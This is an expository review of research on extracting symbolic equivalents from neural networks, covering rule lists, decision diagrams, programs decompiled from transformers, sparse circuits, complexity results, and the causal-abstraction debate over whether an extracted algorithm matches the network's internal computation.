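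For inputs such as sentences and images, a more modest goal is to list the combinations of their parts that affect one decision. *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (Li and Zhang, 2023) uses the sentence "he is a green hand", where "green hand" means a beginner. Neither word has this meaning alone, so the output of a network that handles the phrase correctly should depend on the two words together.

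The effect of a combination S is

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · v(T), summed over every subset T of S,

where v(T) is the network's score when it receives only the inputs in T and neutral values replace the rest, and |S| and |T| are the numbers of inputs in each set. Suppose the score for "beginner" is 0 with both words hidden, 0.2 with only "green", 0.1 with only "hand" and 1.5 with both. The effect of the pair is 1.5 − 0.2 − 0.1 + 0 = 1.2. Adding the effects of the single words, 0.2 and 0.1, gives back the full score of 1.5.

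The effects add up to the score for any function, so this alone is not evidence that the network has learned concepts. Li and Zhang acknowledge that the effects could be just a mathematical transformation. Finding that only a few combinations matter, and that the same ones recur, would count as evidence.

Li and Zhang checked this with networks for tables, images and three-dimensional shapes. For a typical input, only about 20 to 80 combinations had more than 5% of the strongest one's effect. Whether that is a small share depends on how many combinations are possible. For the shapes, they grouped thousands of points into eight to ten parts, such as a motorbike's seat and front wheel. Ten parts allow 1,024 combinations and eight allow 256, so 80 would be about 8% of the total with ten parts and 31% with eight.

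The evidence that combinations recur is stronger. For inputs of the same category, a list of 30 to 100 combinations usually covered more than 60% to 80% of the important ones. When two networks were trained on the same task, 50% to 95% of one network's important combinations were also important in the other, and the share was higher for combinations with stronger effects. For randomly chosen combinations, the share was usually below 5%.

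*Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2023) proves that a network has relatively few such interactions if it meets three conditions. Its score must have no high-order derivatives, which rules out the most intricate dependence on many inputs at once. Its confidence must rise as less of the input is hidden, and must not fall too far when parts are hidden. A few interactions then closely reproduce the network's scores for every way of hiding parts of an input, and the number of ways doubles with each additional part.

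This comes close to a symbolic equivalent, but only for one input and its partly hidden versions. Each new input needs a new calculation. Li and Zhang also found that the combinations recurred less when they added noise to the data or gave some training examples random labels. When they coloured all the birds in a set of photographs blue and the backgrounds red, the networks relied mostly on single patches of the image and hardly combined them. They caution that it is still hard to call these interactions an essential explanation of a network.

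### Short programs from trained transformers

The formulas and interactions describe what a network stores or responds to, but a program can also describe the steps the network takes. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) recover programs from small transformers they trained in the ordinary way. RASP is a programming language whose basic operations correspond to those of a transformer. One operation collects information from selected positions in a text, as attention does, and another transforms the information at each position separately.

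Huang and colleagues first translate the transformer into an equivalent program. The translation is exact if the network's normalization steps, which rescale its vectors, can be replaced with fixed linear ones. They then delete the parts of the program that have little effect on the output, and try to replace the remaining tables of numbers with simple operations such as "select the previous position". They count the result as a success if it matches the transformer's output on at least 90% of inputs. For tasks with several outputs, all of them have to match.

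One four-layer transformer learned to find the most frequent character in a string. Translating it into a program produced 16,201,616 lines, which pruning reduced to three. The pruned program calculates each character's share of the string, uses the shares as scores and converts the scores into probabilities. For the string babcb, the shares are 0.6 for b and 0.2 each for a and c, so b gets the highest probability. A one-layer transformer trained on the same task produced a 56-line program, which also shrank to three lines. In this case, almost all of the larger program's length came from the translation process rather than the task.

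Another program copies strings in which no character occurs twice:

1. At every position, note the character just before it.
2. Find the position whose noted character is the same as the current character.
3. Output the character at that position.

If the transformer is copying the string ktm and has just written k, the program finds the letter that follows k in the string, which is t, and writes it next. Researchers had already proposed this mechanism for copying and had found parts of language models, called induction heads, that work the same way. Huang and colleagues' method recovered the mechanism automatically.

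Other programs still need some human interpretation. The sorting program finds the smallest number larger than the current one, but one of its lines is a fitted function that no simple operation could replace. Huang and colleagues worked out what it does by examining its outputs for sample inputs.

Whether a transformer had a short program equivalent depended on how well it had learned its task. Huang and colleagues trained transformers on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of 51 to 150. The transformers also worked on the longer inputs for eight of eleven algorithmic tasks, and the researchers recovered programs for all eight. For formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules, transformers worked on the longer inputs for 14 of 17, and the researchers recovered programs for nine of those 14. They recovered none for the six tasks and languages where the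 transformers failed on longer inputs.

This fits the idea that a network that has learned a general procedure has a short description, while one that relies on many separate shortcuts may not. But the method failed on five formal languages where the transformer succeeded, so failing to find a program doesn't prove that none exists. The 90% standard also allows a program to differ from its transformer on up to one input in ten, so a successful program may be a good approximation rather than an equivalent.

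### Small circuits in sparse networks

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) made networks easier to read by forcing most of their weights to be zero during training. They trained transformers on Python code, and in the sparsest models only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They then searched each network for the smallest part, or circuit, that could perform each of 20 simple tasks.

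One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections:

1. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. Later in the network, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark, and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string.
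3. That signal determines which closing mark the network predicts.

Gao and colleagues froze everything outside their circuits at its average value, and the networks could still do the tasks. Performance fell severely when they disabled only the circuits, so the circuits were both sufficient and necessary for those tasks.

A second circuit, with 7 nodes and 4 connections, determines whether to close a Python list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages this signal over all the tokens so far, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. Long lists can therefore cause errors, because the extra tokens dilute the signal. The average is 0.1 in a simple list of 10 tokens with one opening bracket, but only 0.05 in a nested list of 40 tokens with two. Gao and colleagues predicted that long lists would mislead the network, and they did. Long lists also misled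 ordinary transformers of similar ability.

This is the clearest case here of a symbolic description that lets people predict behaviour on new inputs. They could suspect from the description, without running the network, that long lists would be a problem.

Gao and colleagues trained these networks to have few connections, so the circuits don't show that ordinary networks are equally readable. In ordinary transformers that predicted Python code equally well, the circuits for the same tasks were about 16 times larger. The three circuits they interpreted by hand were ones that looked simple, and each took about a day of a researcher's work. Some nodes also had uses outside the task. The main parts of the quotation-mark circuit had 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit used only 9 of them.

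Sparse training is also very inefficient, and Gao and colleagues think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. They have not managed to keep the models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. As a possible workaround, they trained sparse models alongside existing ordinary ones, with added layers that translate between the two, but they describe the results as preliminary.

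Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that a whole language model could be written as a simple program, because its training data is so varied. They consider it plausible that language models contain short programs for particular tasks, and point to induction heads as a sign of this, but they have not yet tried to extract any from a language model.

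## How large the symbolic equivalent must be

The size of a symbolic equivalent depends on the function the network computes, the symbolic language, and the inputs the equivalent has to cover. Huang and colleagues cut a 16-million-line translation of a transformer down to three lines, while the census network, with nine hidden units, needed 12,802 rules. Functions with on/off inputs are a good place to start because the sizes of their equivalents can be calculated exactly.

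### Counting and parity with 20 inputs

A network for a 20-member version of the committee vote has 20 inputs, each on (1) or off (0), and outputs 1 if at least 10 of them are on. A single step-function unit can compute this, and one short English sentence describes it.

Written as an "or of ands", the function is a list of terms that each require certain inputs to be on or off, and the output is 1 if at least one term holds. A set of if-then rules with the same conclusion has this form. When exactly ten inputs are on, some term must hold, and that term must require all ten to be on. If it left one out, we could switch that input off and the term would still hold, wrongly giving 1 with only nine on. The term cannot hold for any other set of exactly ten, so each set of ten needs its own term. That makes C(20, 10) = 184,756 terms, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from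 n.

*Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* (2020) uses "M-of-N" rules, which are true when at least M of N listed conditions are true. It measures a rule's complexity by the number of conditions in its shortest "or of ands", M × C(N, M). "At least 10 of 20" scores 1,847,560, the maximum for 20 conditions, though most people would understand the rule at once.

Suppose instead that the network outputs 1 if an odd number of inputs are on. No single unit can compute this, since with two inputs it is the exclusive or, but a network of twenty hidden step-function units and an output unit can. The first hidden unit switches on if at least one input is on, the second if at least two are, and so on. The output unit adds their outputs with alternating weights of +1 and −1. With three inputs on, the sum is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, and with four it is 0.

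Every term in the "or of ands" now has to include all 20 inputs. If a term left one out, switching that input would change odd to even without affecting the term. Each term therefore covers only one combination of inputs. Half of the 2²⁰ combinations are odd, so the list has 524,288 terms and is the truth table without its even rows.

An ordered decision diagram needs only 39 tests, because it only has to keep track of whether the count so far is odd or even. It has one test for the first input and two for each of the other 19, one for an odd count and one for an even count. A decision tree needs 1,048,575 tests because it cannot merge identical branches.

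For "at least 10", the diagram must track the count itself, but 110 tests are enough. A path stays undecided while it includes 0 to 9 inputs that are on and 0 to 10 that are off, which gives 10 × 11 combinations, with one test for each.

A diagram can be much larger than the equivalent "or of ands" if it tests the inputs in a bad order. Suppose the inputs form ten pairs, 1 with 11, 2 with 12 and so on, and the output is 1 if both members of at least one pair are on. The "or of ands" has ten terms of two conditions each. A diagram needs 20 tests if it tests the members of each pair one after the other, but 2,046 if it tests the inputs in numerical order, because it then has to distinguish every combination of the first ten inputs before it reaches their partners.

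| | At least 10 on | Odd number on | Any pair on |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of all inputs that give 1 | 616,666 | 524,288 | 989,527 |
| "Or of ands" (terms) | 184,756 | 524,288 | 10 |
| Ordered decision diagram (tests) | 110 | 39 | 20 or 2,046 |
| Step-function network (units) | 1 | 21 | 11 |

For some functions, no variable order keeps the decision diagram small. For example, the diagram for the middle digit of the product of two binary numbers grows exponentially with the length of the numbers, whatever the order, although long multiplication gives a circuit of modest size.

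The domain can matter just as much. If the 20 inputs are the lights of a level gauge that fills from the bottom, only 21 combinations occur. "At least 10 are on" then means the same as "light 10 is on". "An odd number are on" needs only ten terms: light 1 is on and light 2 is off, or light 3 is on and light 4 is off, and so on. But these terms are right only while the gauge works. If light 2 fails when the first three lights should be on, only lights 1 and 3 are on, so the first term holds even though the number of lights on is even.

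### Counting linear regions

For a ReLU network with real-number inputs, Chu and colleagues' rule list has one rule per linear region. A network with 64 hidden units has 2⁶⁴ on/off patterns, but if it has few inputs, most of these patterns can never occur.

Take two inputs and one hidden layer. Each unit switches on or off along a straight line in the plane. The first line divides the plane in two. The second crosses the first at most once and so adds at most two regions, the third adds at most three, and so on. With 64 units there are at most 1 + (1 + 2 + … + 64) = 2,081 regions. For n units and d inputs, the limit is

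C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d).

With 64 units and ten inputs, this is about 1.8 × 10¹¹. With 64 or more inputs, it equals 2⁶⁴, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, so it does not reduce the count for the image network, which has 784 inputs.

Extra layers can create many more regions by folding the input space. In the exclusive-or network, the output rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as the sum of the inputs goes from 0 to 2. If we feed this output into both inputs of a second copy, the second copy's sum goes from 0 to 2 and back, so its output rises and falls twice. Each further copy doubles the number of straight pieces, so ten copies, with 20 hidden units, produce 1,024. A single hidden layer of 20 units can produce at most 21 pieces along the same line. A decision tree needs a separate leaf for each of the 1,024 pieces, but a program can repeat one step ten times in a short loop. The number of regions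 therefore measures the size of a tree or a rule list, but not of every symbolic equivalent.

Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014) extended the folding argument to more inputs in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*. For L hidden layers of n units each, with n at least as large as d, they proved that some choice of weights gives at least

⌊n/d⌋^(d(L−1)) × [C(n, 0) + … + C(n, d)]

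regions, where ⌊n/d⌋ is n/d rounded down. With two inputs and four layers of 16 units, this is 8⁶ × 137, or about 36 million. The same 64 units in one layer give at most 2,081.

This requires specific weights that ordinary training may never find. Hanin and Rolnick (2019) studied more typical networks in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* and proved that with random starting weights, the average number of regions is at most about (TN)ᵈ/d!, where N is the total number of hidden units and T is a constant that doesn't depend on the number of layers. With T = 1, 64 units and two inputs, this gives 2,048, close to the limit for a single layer.

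They also counted regions during training, on two-dimensional slices through the input space. The counts stayed close to this prediction, even when the networks had to memorise random labels, so training doesn't seem to produce the elaborate folding that depth makes possible. But these counts cover only two dimensions, and the number of regions grows very quickly with the number of inputs. For 784 inputs and 10,000 hidden units, the formula with T = 1 gives about 10¹²⁰⁵ regions.

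### Trees that cover only the data

RENTT, the conversion program by Monke and colleagues, builds branches only for on/off patterns that occur in the data, so the amount of data limits the size of the tree. A tree built from 150 flowers has at most 150 leaves, however large the network is, and each extra hidden unit adds at most one test per path.

This helps to explain why the program's running time and memory use grow so slowly. Monke and colleagues measured both, and found that memory use grew roughly as the number of hidden units to the power 1.7 to 1.9, so doubling the number of units multiplied the memory needed by between 3.2 and 3.7. They fitted these curves to results from data sets with 150, 768 and 1,728 examples, so the projections for networks with 10,000 units may be too low for larger data sets. They regard memory as the main obstacle to practical use.

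They also list the sizes of individual trees, including these:

| What the network learned | Examples in the data | Hidden units | Nodes in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute value of a number | – | 8 + 4 | 39 |
| 4x₁ + x₂ + 0.001x₃ | – | 8 + 4 | 48 |
| Quality of a wine | 178 | 8 + 4 | 68 |
| Acceptability of a car | 1,728 | 8 + 4 | 398 |
| Type of forest on a plot of land | 581,012 | 64 + 32 | 7,638,684 |

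The first two trees are much larger than they need to be. One test and two formulas are enough for the absolute value, and the second function is a single formula with no tests. The networks approximated both functions almost perfectly. The trees are larger than necessary partly because each path has a level for every hidden unit, even where all the data take the same branch.

The forest network, the largest in the list, has about 5,800 weights and biases, but its tree has 7.6 million nodes, about 13 for every plot of land in the data. Each test can involve all 54 features, so the tree may contain about 13 times as many numbers as the data set.

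Even this tree doesn't cover every input. Monke and colleagues used both the training data and the test data to decide which branches to keep, so the tree's 88% accuracy, the same as the network's, doesn't measure how well it handles inputs with new on/off patterns. Adding a branch for such an input requires the original network. Monke and colleagues mention a safer method that removes only branches no input can reach, but expect it to need significantly more time and memory. They consider the trees too complex to understand, and use them to calculate how much each input contributes to an output.

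### Compact languages and easy questions

*A Knowledge Compilation Map* (Darwiche and Marquis, 2002) compares languages for representing functions with on/off inputs by how compact they are and which questions they make easy to answer. One language counts as at least as compact as another if anything written in the second has an equivalent in the first that is at most polynomially larger. A question is easy if an algorithm can always answer it in polynomial time. The table shows part of the map.

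| Language | Does any input give 1? | Do all inputs give 1? | How many inputs give 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit with "and", "or" and "not" | hard | hard | hard |
| "Or of ands" | easy | hard | hard |
| Ordered decision diagram | easy | easy | easy |
| List of all inputs that give 1 | easy | easy | easy |

Circuits are the most compact of these languages, but questions about them are the hardest to answer. Lists make every question easy to answer but are often enormous. With an "or of ands", it is easy to tell whether some input gives 1, because any term without a contradiction describes such an input. Counting the inputs that give 1 is hard because the terms overlap. In the example with ten pairs, each term covers 262,144 inputs, so adding up the terms gives 2,621,440, which is more than the 1,048,576 inputs that exist.

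The pattern has exceptions, such as the "or of ands" for "an odd number are on", which is far larger than the decision diagram but makes fewer questions easy. Still, no language can be both compact for every function and easy to question, unless most computer scientists are wrong about NP-complete problems. A small circuit can take a logic puzzle of a fixed size and a proposed solution, and output 1 if the solution is correct, because checking a solution is quick. If this circuit had a small equivalent in a language that makes it easy to fix some inputs and ask whether any setting of the rest gives 1, we could fix the inputs that describe the puzzle and easily find out whether it has a solution. The same equivalent would work for every puzzle of that size.

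The results of Barceló and colleagues already implied that no fast algorithm can convert every ReLU network into a decision diagram. The puzzle argument shows that even with unlimited time, some compact networks would have only very large diagrams, because a network can reproduce the puzzle-checking circuit at a similar size.

Audemard et al. (2021) applied this kind of comparison to nine questions used to explain or check a classifier. All nine are easy for decision trees, but none is easy for an "or of ands" (a set of if-then rules with the same conclusion), a random forest (which combines the answers of many trees) or a neural network with on/off inputs. By this standard, converting a network into such a set of rules gains nothing in the worst case. Converting it into a tree makes all nine easy relative to the size of the tree, but the tree may be too large to store.

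### Removing redundant rules

An extracted rule set can be longer than necessary. Lehmann, Bader and Hitzler, in *Extracting Reduced Logic Programs from Artificial Neural Networks*, start with the obvious method, which turns each true output in the network's truth table into a rule. They say these rules are usually highly redundant and as hard to understand as the network.

They then reduce the rules by deleting rules whose conditions contradict each other, repeated conditions within a rule, and rules that a more general rule already covers. For example, "C if A" makes "C if A and B" unnecessary.

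Lehmann and colleagues prove that if the rules don't use "not", each function they can express has exactly one reduced program, which is also the shortest. Their algorithm finds it by going through the inputs from the fewest true values to the most, adding a rule only if no earlier rule covers the case. "At least 10 of 20" is a function of this kind, and its shortest program has 184,756 rules, so even the shortest program in a language can be unreadable.

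With "not", a function can have several shortest programs. With the variables renamed, their example has inputs A, B and C and output D. Two rules are the same in both programs:

- D if A and C
- D if not A and not C

One program adds the rule "D if B and not A", and the other adds "D if B and C". Either rule covers the only case left by the first two rules, in which A is false and B and C are true. In that case, D is true partly because A is false under the first program, but partly because C is true under the second. Both programs are correct and equally short, and the network's outputs provide no reason to prefer one of them.

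Lehmann and colleagues also tried a faster algorithm that repeatedly adds the rule covering the most remaining cases. It doesn't always find a shortest program. For one function, it could return five rules or six, depending on how it broke ties.

In a small test, a network was trained on invented facts about the Loch Ness monster, using five true-or-false properties. The obvious method gave 72 rules, which the reduction cut to the five that had generated the training data.

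Another test used a standard set of puzzles instead of a trained network. In one puzzle, the answer is yes if exactly two of six attributes have the value 1. There are 15 ways to choose the two attributes, so 15 rules would be enough if each could state directly that an attribute is not 1. But Lehmann and colleagues coded four of the attributes with two true-or-false variables each, with 1 meaning that both were true. "Not 1" then means that the first is false or the second is false, which takes two rules. The shortest rule set they found had 104 rules, mostly because of this choice of variables.

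### Finding short rules and checking them

*On the complexity of rule extraction from neural networks and network-querying* (Golea, 1996) shows that finding the shortest "or of ands" equivalent to a trained network is NP-hard. We can build a network that outputs 1 for solutions to a given logic puzzle and 0 for all other inputs. If the puzzle has no solution, the network never outputs 1, and its shortest equivalent is an empty list. We could therefore use an algorithm that always finds the shortest equivalent to determine whether the puzzle can be solved.

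People often extract rules with faster methods that use random sampling or approximation, so the rules may be wrong. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2025) proves that checking them is hard too. For ReLU networks, deciding whether a rule holds for every input is coNP-complete, even if the rule's conditions only compare individual input features with thresholds. It is also coNP-complete for rules such as "if an applicant is approved, a similar applicant with a higher income is approved too". A counterexample is easy to confirm by running the network, but it is hard to prove that none exists.

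Checking the rules without the network can also be hard. Wurm proves that it is coNP-hard to decide whether any ReLU network could obey all the rules in a set, and also coNP-hard to decide whether the rules determine the output for every input. Someone with a complete set of if-then rules could therefore have no practical way to find out whether they contradict each other.

Wurm also shows that a finite set of rules whose conclusions mention only the output, such as "the output is 0.95" or "the output is above 0.9", cannot determine a ReLU network's output for every real-number input unless that output is constant. Such a set can specify only finitely many exact values, but a ReLU network's output is continuous, so it takes infinitely many values if it varies at all. Rules taken from a ReLU tree avoid this limit because their conclusions are formulas that include the inputs.

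### Whether trained networks are worst cases

The hardness results show that some networks are difficult to convert or check, but trained networks may be easier. Training data usually contain patterns, and a network that has learned a simple pattern may have a short equivalent.

Lehmann and colleagues' experiments give some support to this reply. They generated 1,000 random functions with ten true-or-false inputs and found an average of 584 irreducible rules per function, meaning correct rules that would become wrong if they lost any condition. The puzzle about exactly two attributes, which also has ten true-or-false inputs, had 104, and another puzzle with the same inputs had four. These results show that a function with a simple pattern can have far fewer irreducible rules than a random one, although the puzzles were not trained networks.

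Hanin and Rolnick found far fewer regions in trained networks than the theoretical maximum. Monke and colleagues noticed that some of their networks used only one linear formula on the data, and suggest that these networks were more complex than the task required. The compiled digit classifiers needed only a few hundred to a few thousand nodes. Huang and colleagues found short programs only for transformers that also worked on longer inputs.

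But training doesn't guarantee a small equivalent. The forest tree has millions of nodes, even though it covers only the patterns in the data and came from a network with 96 hidden units. These experiments all used small networks, so they are weak evidence about the size of equivalents for the largest models.

Memorised information also sets a minimum size in every language. Suppose a network has memorised random labels for 60,000 images, each from one of ten classes. There are 10⁶⁰⁰⁰⁰ ways to assign the labels, so a description that identifies one of them needs about 200,000 bits on average. That is only about 25 kilobytes, but the description would be a list of labels with no pattern to help a reader. If the network has also learned simple rules, an exact equivalent must still contain everything the network memorised case by case.

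## Whether the symbolic equivalent works as the network does

A symbolic equivalent can be short and still compute its outputs by a different method from the network. The difference matters to anyone who wants to repair the network or predict what it will do on inputs outside the domain where the two agree.

### Adding from a table and adding by carrying

Suppose one system adds two-digit numbers by looking up the answer in a table with an entry for each of the 10,000 pairs of numbers from 00 to 99. A second system adds the ones digits, carries 1 if their sum is above 9, and then adds the tens digits and the carry. It only has to store the 100 sums of two single digits. Both systems give the same answer to every problem.

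The large table and the carrying system go wrong in different ways when damaged. One wrong entry in the table makes one of the 10,000 answers wrong. If the carrying system has the wrong sum for 7 + 4, it gets 199 problems wrong. These are the 100 with 7 and 4 as the ones digits and the 100 with 7 and 4 as the tens digits, counting 77 + 44 only once because it is in both groups. If the system stops carrying from the ones column, 4,500 of its answers are 10 too small.

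The table and the carrying system also extend differently to larger numbers. The table has no entry for 127 + 364, and a table for three-digit numbers would need a million entries. The carrying system repeats the same step for a third column and needs no new sums.

### Weak and strong equivalence

In *Computation and Cognition* (1984), the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn called two systems weakly equivalent if they compute the same function, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm. The two adding systems are only weakly equivalent. Pylyshyn thought that timing could be evidence of strong equivalence. Someone who adds by carrying should take longer on 27 + 64, which needs a carry, than on 21 + 64, while someone who looks up the answers should take the same time on both.

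A few years later, he and the philosopher Jerry Fodor applied a related distinction to neural networks. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), they observed that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. They argued that this is because mental symbols have parts that can be recombined, and that nothing about neural networks in general guarantees this ability. A network with this structure, they said, might merely implement a symbolic system, as electronic circuits implement a program. The symbolic system would then be the theory of how the mind works, and the network a theory of its machinery.

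A network that implements a symbolic system must therefore do more than produce the same outputs. A truth table of a network's outputs is only weakly equivalent to the network. A program that writes out the network's computation follows it step by step, but is no easier to read. For symbolic descriptions between these two extremes, we need a way to tell whether they match what happens inside the network.

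### Changing the network and the algorithm together

One way to test whether the symbolic equivalent works as the network does is to change something inside the network, make the matching change in the equivalent, and compare the outputs. The exclusive-or network computes ReLU(x + y) − 2·ReLU(x + y − 1), so when x + y is 1.5, it outputs 1.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.5. Forcing the second hidden unit to 0 changes the output to 1.5. In the equivalent decision tree, the matching change is to answer "no" to the test "Is x + y > 1?" whatever the sum is. The tree then reaches the leaf x + y, which also gives 1.5.

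Forcing the first unit to 0 instead makes the network output −1. The matching leaf, 2 − 2x − 2y, also gives −1. Removing this unreachable leaf leaves the tree's outputs unchanged, but the tree then no longer shows what happens when the first unit is forced to 0. The two-rule logic program for the same function has no part that corresponds to either unit. The first unit is on if at least one input is 1, and the second is on only if the sum exceeds 1, whereas each rule requires one input to be 1 and the other 0.

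Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, base an account of implementation on comparisons like these. They treat the network and the algorithm as causal models, meaning sets of variables with a function that calculates each variable from others. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if

τ(Run(L with change i)) = Run(H with change ω(i))

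for every change i in a chosen set. Here L is the network, H is the algorithm, τ translates the network's states into the algorithm's, and ω translates changes to the network into changes to the algorithm. In other words, changing the network and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating the change and then running the algorithm.

Trained networks rarely keep one variable in one unit, so researchers usually need an alignment map, which is a function that assigns the network's internal states to the algorithm's variables. To test whether a network that adds two-digit numbers uses a carry, they would proceed as follows:

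1. Run the network on 27 + 64, where the carry is 1, and on 18 + 11, where it is 0. Record the internal state for each.
2. Use the map to rewrite both states in new coordinates, some of which are supposed to hold the carry.
3. Copy those coordinates from the second state into the first, and use the map in reverse to get back to the network's own units.
4. Let the network finish. Without its carry, 27 + 64 should come out as 81.

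Repeating this for many pairs of problems gives the share of cases in which the network's answer matches the algorithm's prediction. A common method, distributed alignment search, trains the map to maximize that share while keeping the network's weights fixed.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the need for a map with a yes-or-no task about two pairs of objects. The answer is yes if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The obvious algorithm compares the objects within each pair, then compares the two results. In a network built by hand, the units ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁) are both 0 exactly when the first two inputs are equal, so together they encode the first comparison. Earlier experiments had found no such groups of units in a trained network, but they did find both comparisons after rotating the space of the units' values, so that each new coordinate was a weighted sum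 of the old ones.

### When the map does the work

A map can also supply a step that the system leaves out. Suppose another system solves the four-object task by storing whether the first pair match and working out the final answer from all four objects in a single step. It never stores whether the second pair match, but a map can calculate this from the first comparison and the final answer, because the second pair match exactly when those two values agree. With that map, the system counts as carrying out the two-comparison algorithm.

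Geiger and colleagues, who give this example, point out that the corresponding interventions are awkward, because changing only the result of the first comparison requires replacing the functions behind both stored values. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) similarly notes that exact agreement under corresponding interventions does not by itself establish where in the network each variable of the algorithm is represented.

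Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that a sufficiently free map can always do this. They make five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed, as texts can, or images with a fixed set of pixel values.
2. Different inputs always produce different internal states, in every layer.
3. For each possible output, every layer has some state that would produce it.
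4. The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
5. The network solves the task, so it gives the same outputs as the algorithm.

Under these assumptions, any algorithm that solves the task has an alignment map that makes the network match the algorithm perfectly whenever an intervention swaps in values from other inputs.

The second and third assumptions suggest why. The second means that a state contains everything about the input, so a map can compute from it whatever the algorithm would have calculated. Under the third, some state always leads to the output the algorithm would give after a swap, and the map can translate the swapped variables into that state. A network that had memorised all 10,000 sums could therefore pass a test for carrying, provided it met the assumptions. The theorem starts from weak equivalence, the fifth assumption, and shows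 that with an unrestricted map the test for something stronger adds nothing.

Not every network meets the assumptions. In the exclusive-or network, the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) both set the hidden units to 1 and 0, so no map can recover which input was on from the hidden layer. Sutter and colleagues argue that the second assumption is realistic for language models. They prove that transformers with random starting weights almost surely satisfy it if they compute with unlimited precision.

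### Finding an algorithm in an untrained network

The theorem proves only that a map exists, and the map might be impossible to find. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained three kinds of map. The first uses the network's units as they are, the second rotates them, and the third is itself a neural network that can be run backwards.

The first experiment used the four-object task and a network with three layers of 16 units that solved it almost perfectly. With rotations, the match with the two-comparison algorithm was much worse in the third layer than in the first two, which seemed to show where in the network the comparisons took place. With the neural map, the match was nearly perfect in all three layers. The most complex map also reached a match of over 80% on an untrained network with random weights.

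The neural maps failed to find a different algorithm, which copies the first object and then works out the answer in one step. All three kinds of map scored about 50% for it, roughly what guessing would give on a yes-or-no question. The researchers suspect that their neural map was too small.

The second task used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. Sutter and colleagues looked for it in Pythia language models of four sizes, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest models learned the task. Yet the neural maps matched the algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size.

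These results go further than the theorem, since the untrained models violate its fifth assumption. They are also hard to dismiss, because an untrained model has no procedure for finding the right name. The procedure must have come from the map, which had been trained to produce the right answers.

### Rocks, walls and automata

Philosophers met this problem before anyone tried to align algorithms with language models. In 1988, Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed set of states according to rules. For example, a rock that warms slightly over four minutes passes through four different physical states. If we let "on" stand for the first or third state and "off" for the second or fourth, the rock has gone through the whole sequence of a machine that goes on, off, on, off. John Searle similarly wrote that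 the wall behind him was running the WordStar word processor, because some pattern in its molecules would have the same form as the program.

David Chalmers replied that a machine's rules also determine what it would have done from another starting state or with another input, while Putnam's mapping covers only what the rock actually did. Chalmers found that requiring an object to match these other possible cases was not enough for the simplest automata, because an object with a reliable clock and an adjustable dial could still do so for any automaton without inputs. He therefore turned to automata whose states have several components, and required each component to correspond to its own part of the object, with the right causal relations between the parts.

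Geiger and colleagues regard the 2025 theorem as a stronger version of Putnam's argument because it holds even under causal and counterfactual requirements. It holds under them because the network's parts can be redefined freely. Chalmers wanted each component to have a distinct place in the object, but a variable produced by an unrestricted map can depend on every unit in a layer.

Odense and d'Avila Garcez reach the same conclusion for logical encodings and cite Putnam. If any state of a network may stand for any set of situations, a network that settles into one stable state encodes any set of statements. The four-unit network, for example, always settles into the same state. If we let that state stand for all the situations in which the rules of chess hold, the network "encodes" those rules. The later paper *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics* (d'Avila Garcez and Odense, 2025) notes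 that without a principled way of representing logic, every network represents all possible logical knowledge.

The obvious remedy is to restrict the mapping, but the restriction can be too strict. If each basic statement must have its own neuron, as in the four-unit network, no finite network can encode a theory about infinitely many objects. Odense and d'Avila Garcez therefore also allow patterns across several neurons to represent statements.

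### Allowing only simple maps

Most researchers who look for algorithms in networks allow only linear maps, usually rotations. Besides being convenient, linear maps pick out information that the next layer can easily use, because each layer begins by taking weighted sums of the previous layer's values. The experiments on names give the restriction some support. In the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the match found by linear maps rose during training roughly in step with the model's success at the task. Sutter and colleagues say that this inclines them towards linear maps, but that they cannot justify the intuition formally.

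Networks do not always store information linearly, though. Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols. Each symbol had its own direction in state space, and its position in the sequence determined the vector's length along that direction. A search limited to linear maps could miss a variable stored this way.

A linear map can also find variables that the network doesn't use. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with an invented grammar rule in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. No competent model of English follows this rule, but a test can still find it, as a small example shows.

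Suppose a model's state includes two numbers, g and n. The model sets g to −1 for "the man" and 1 for "the woman", and sets n to −1 for both. It chooses a plural verb if n is positive and a singular verb if n is negative. Suppose also that the map describes the state by u = g and v = n − g. For "the man", u is −1 and v is 0. If we replace this u with the woman's, which is 1, and leave v alone, translating back gives g = 1 and n = v + u = 1, so the model chooses a plural verb. The invented rule predicts this result, although the model never uses g to choose a verb. The swap works because the map links g, which distinguishes the inputs, to n, which is unrelated to g in the model but determines the verb.

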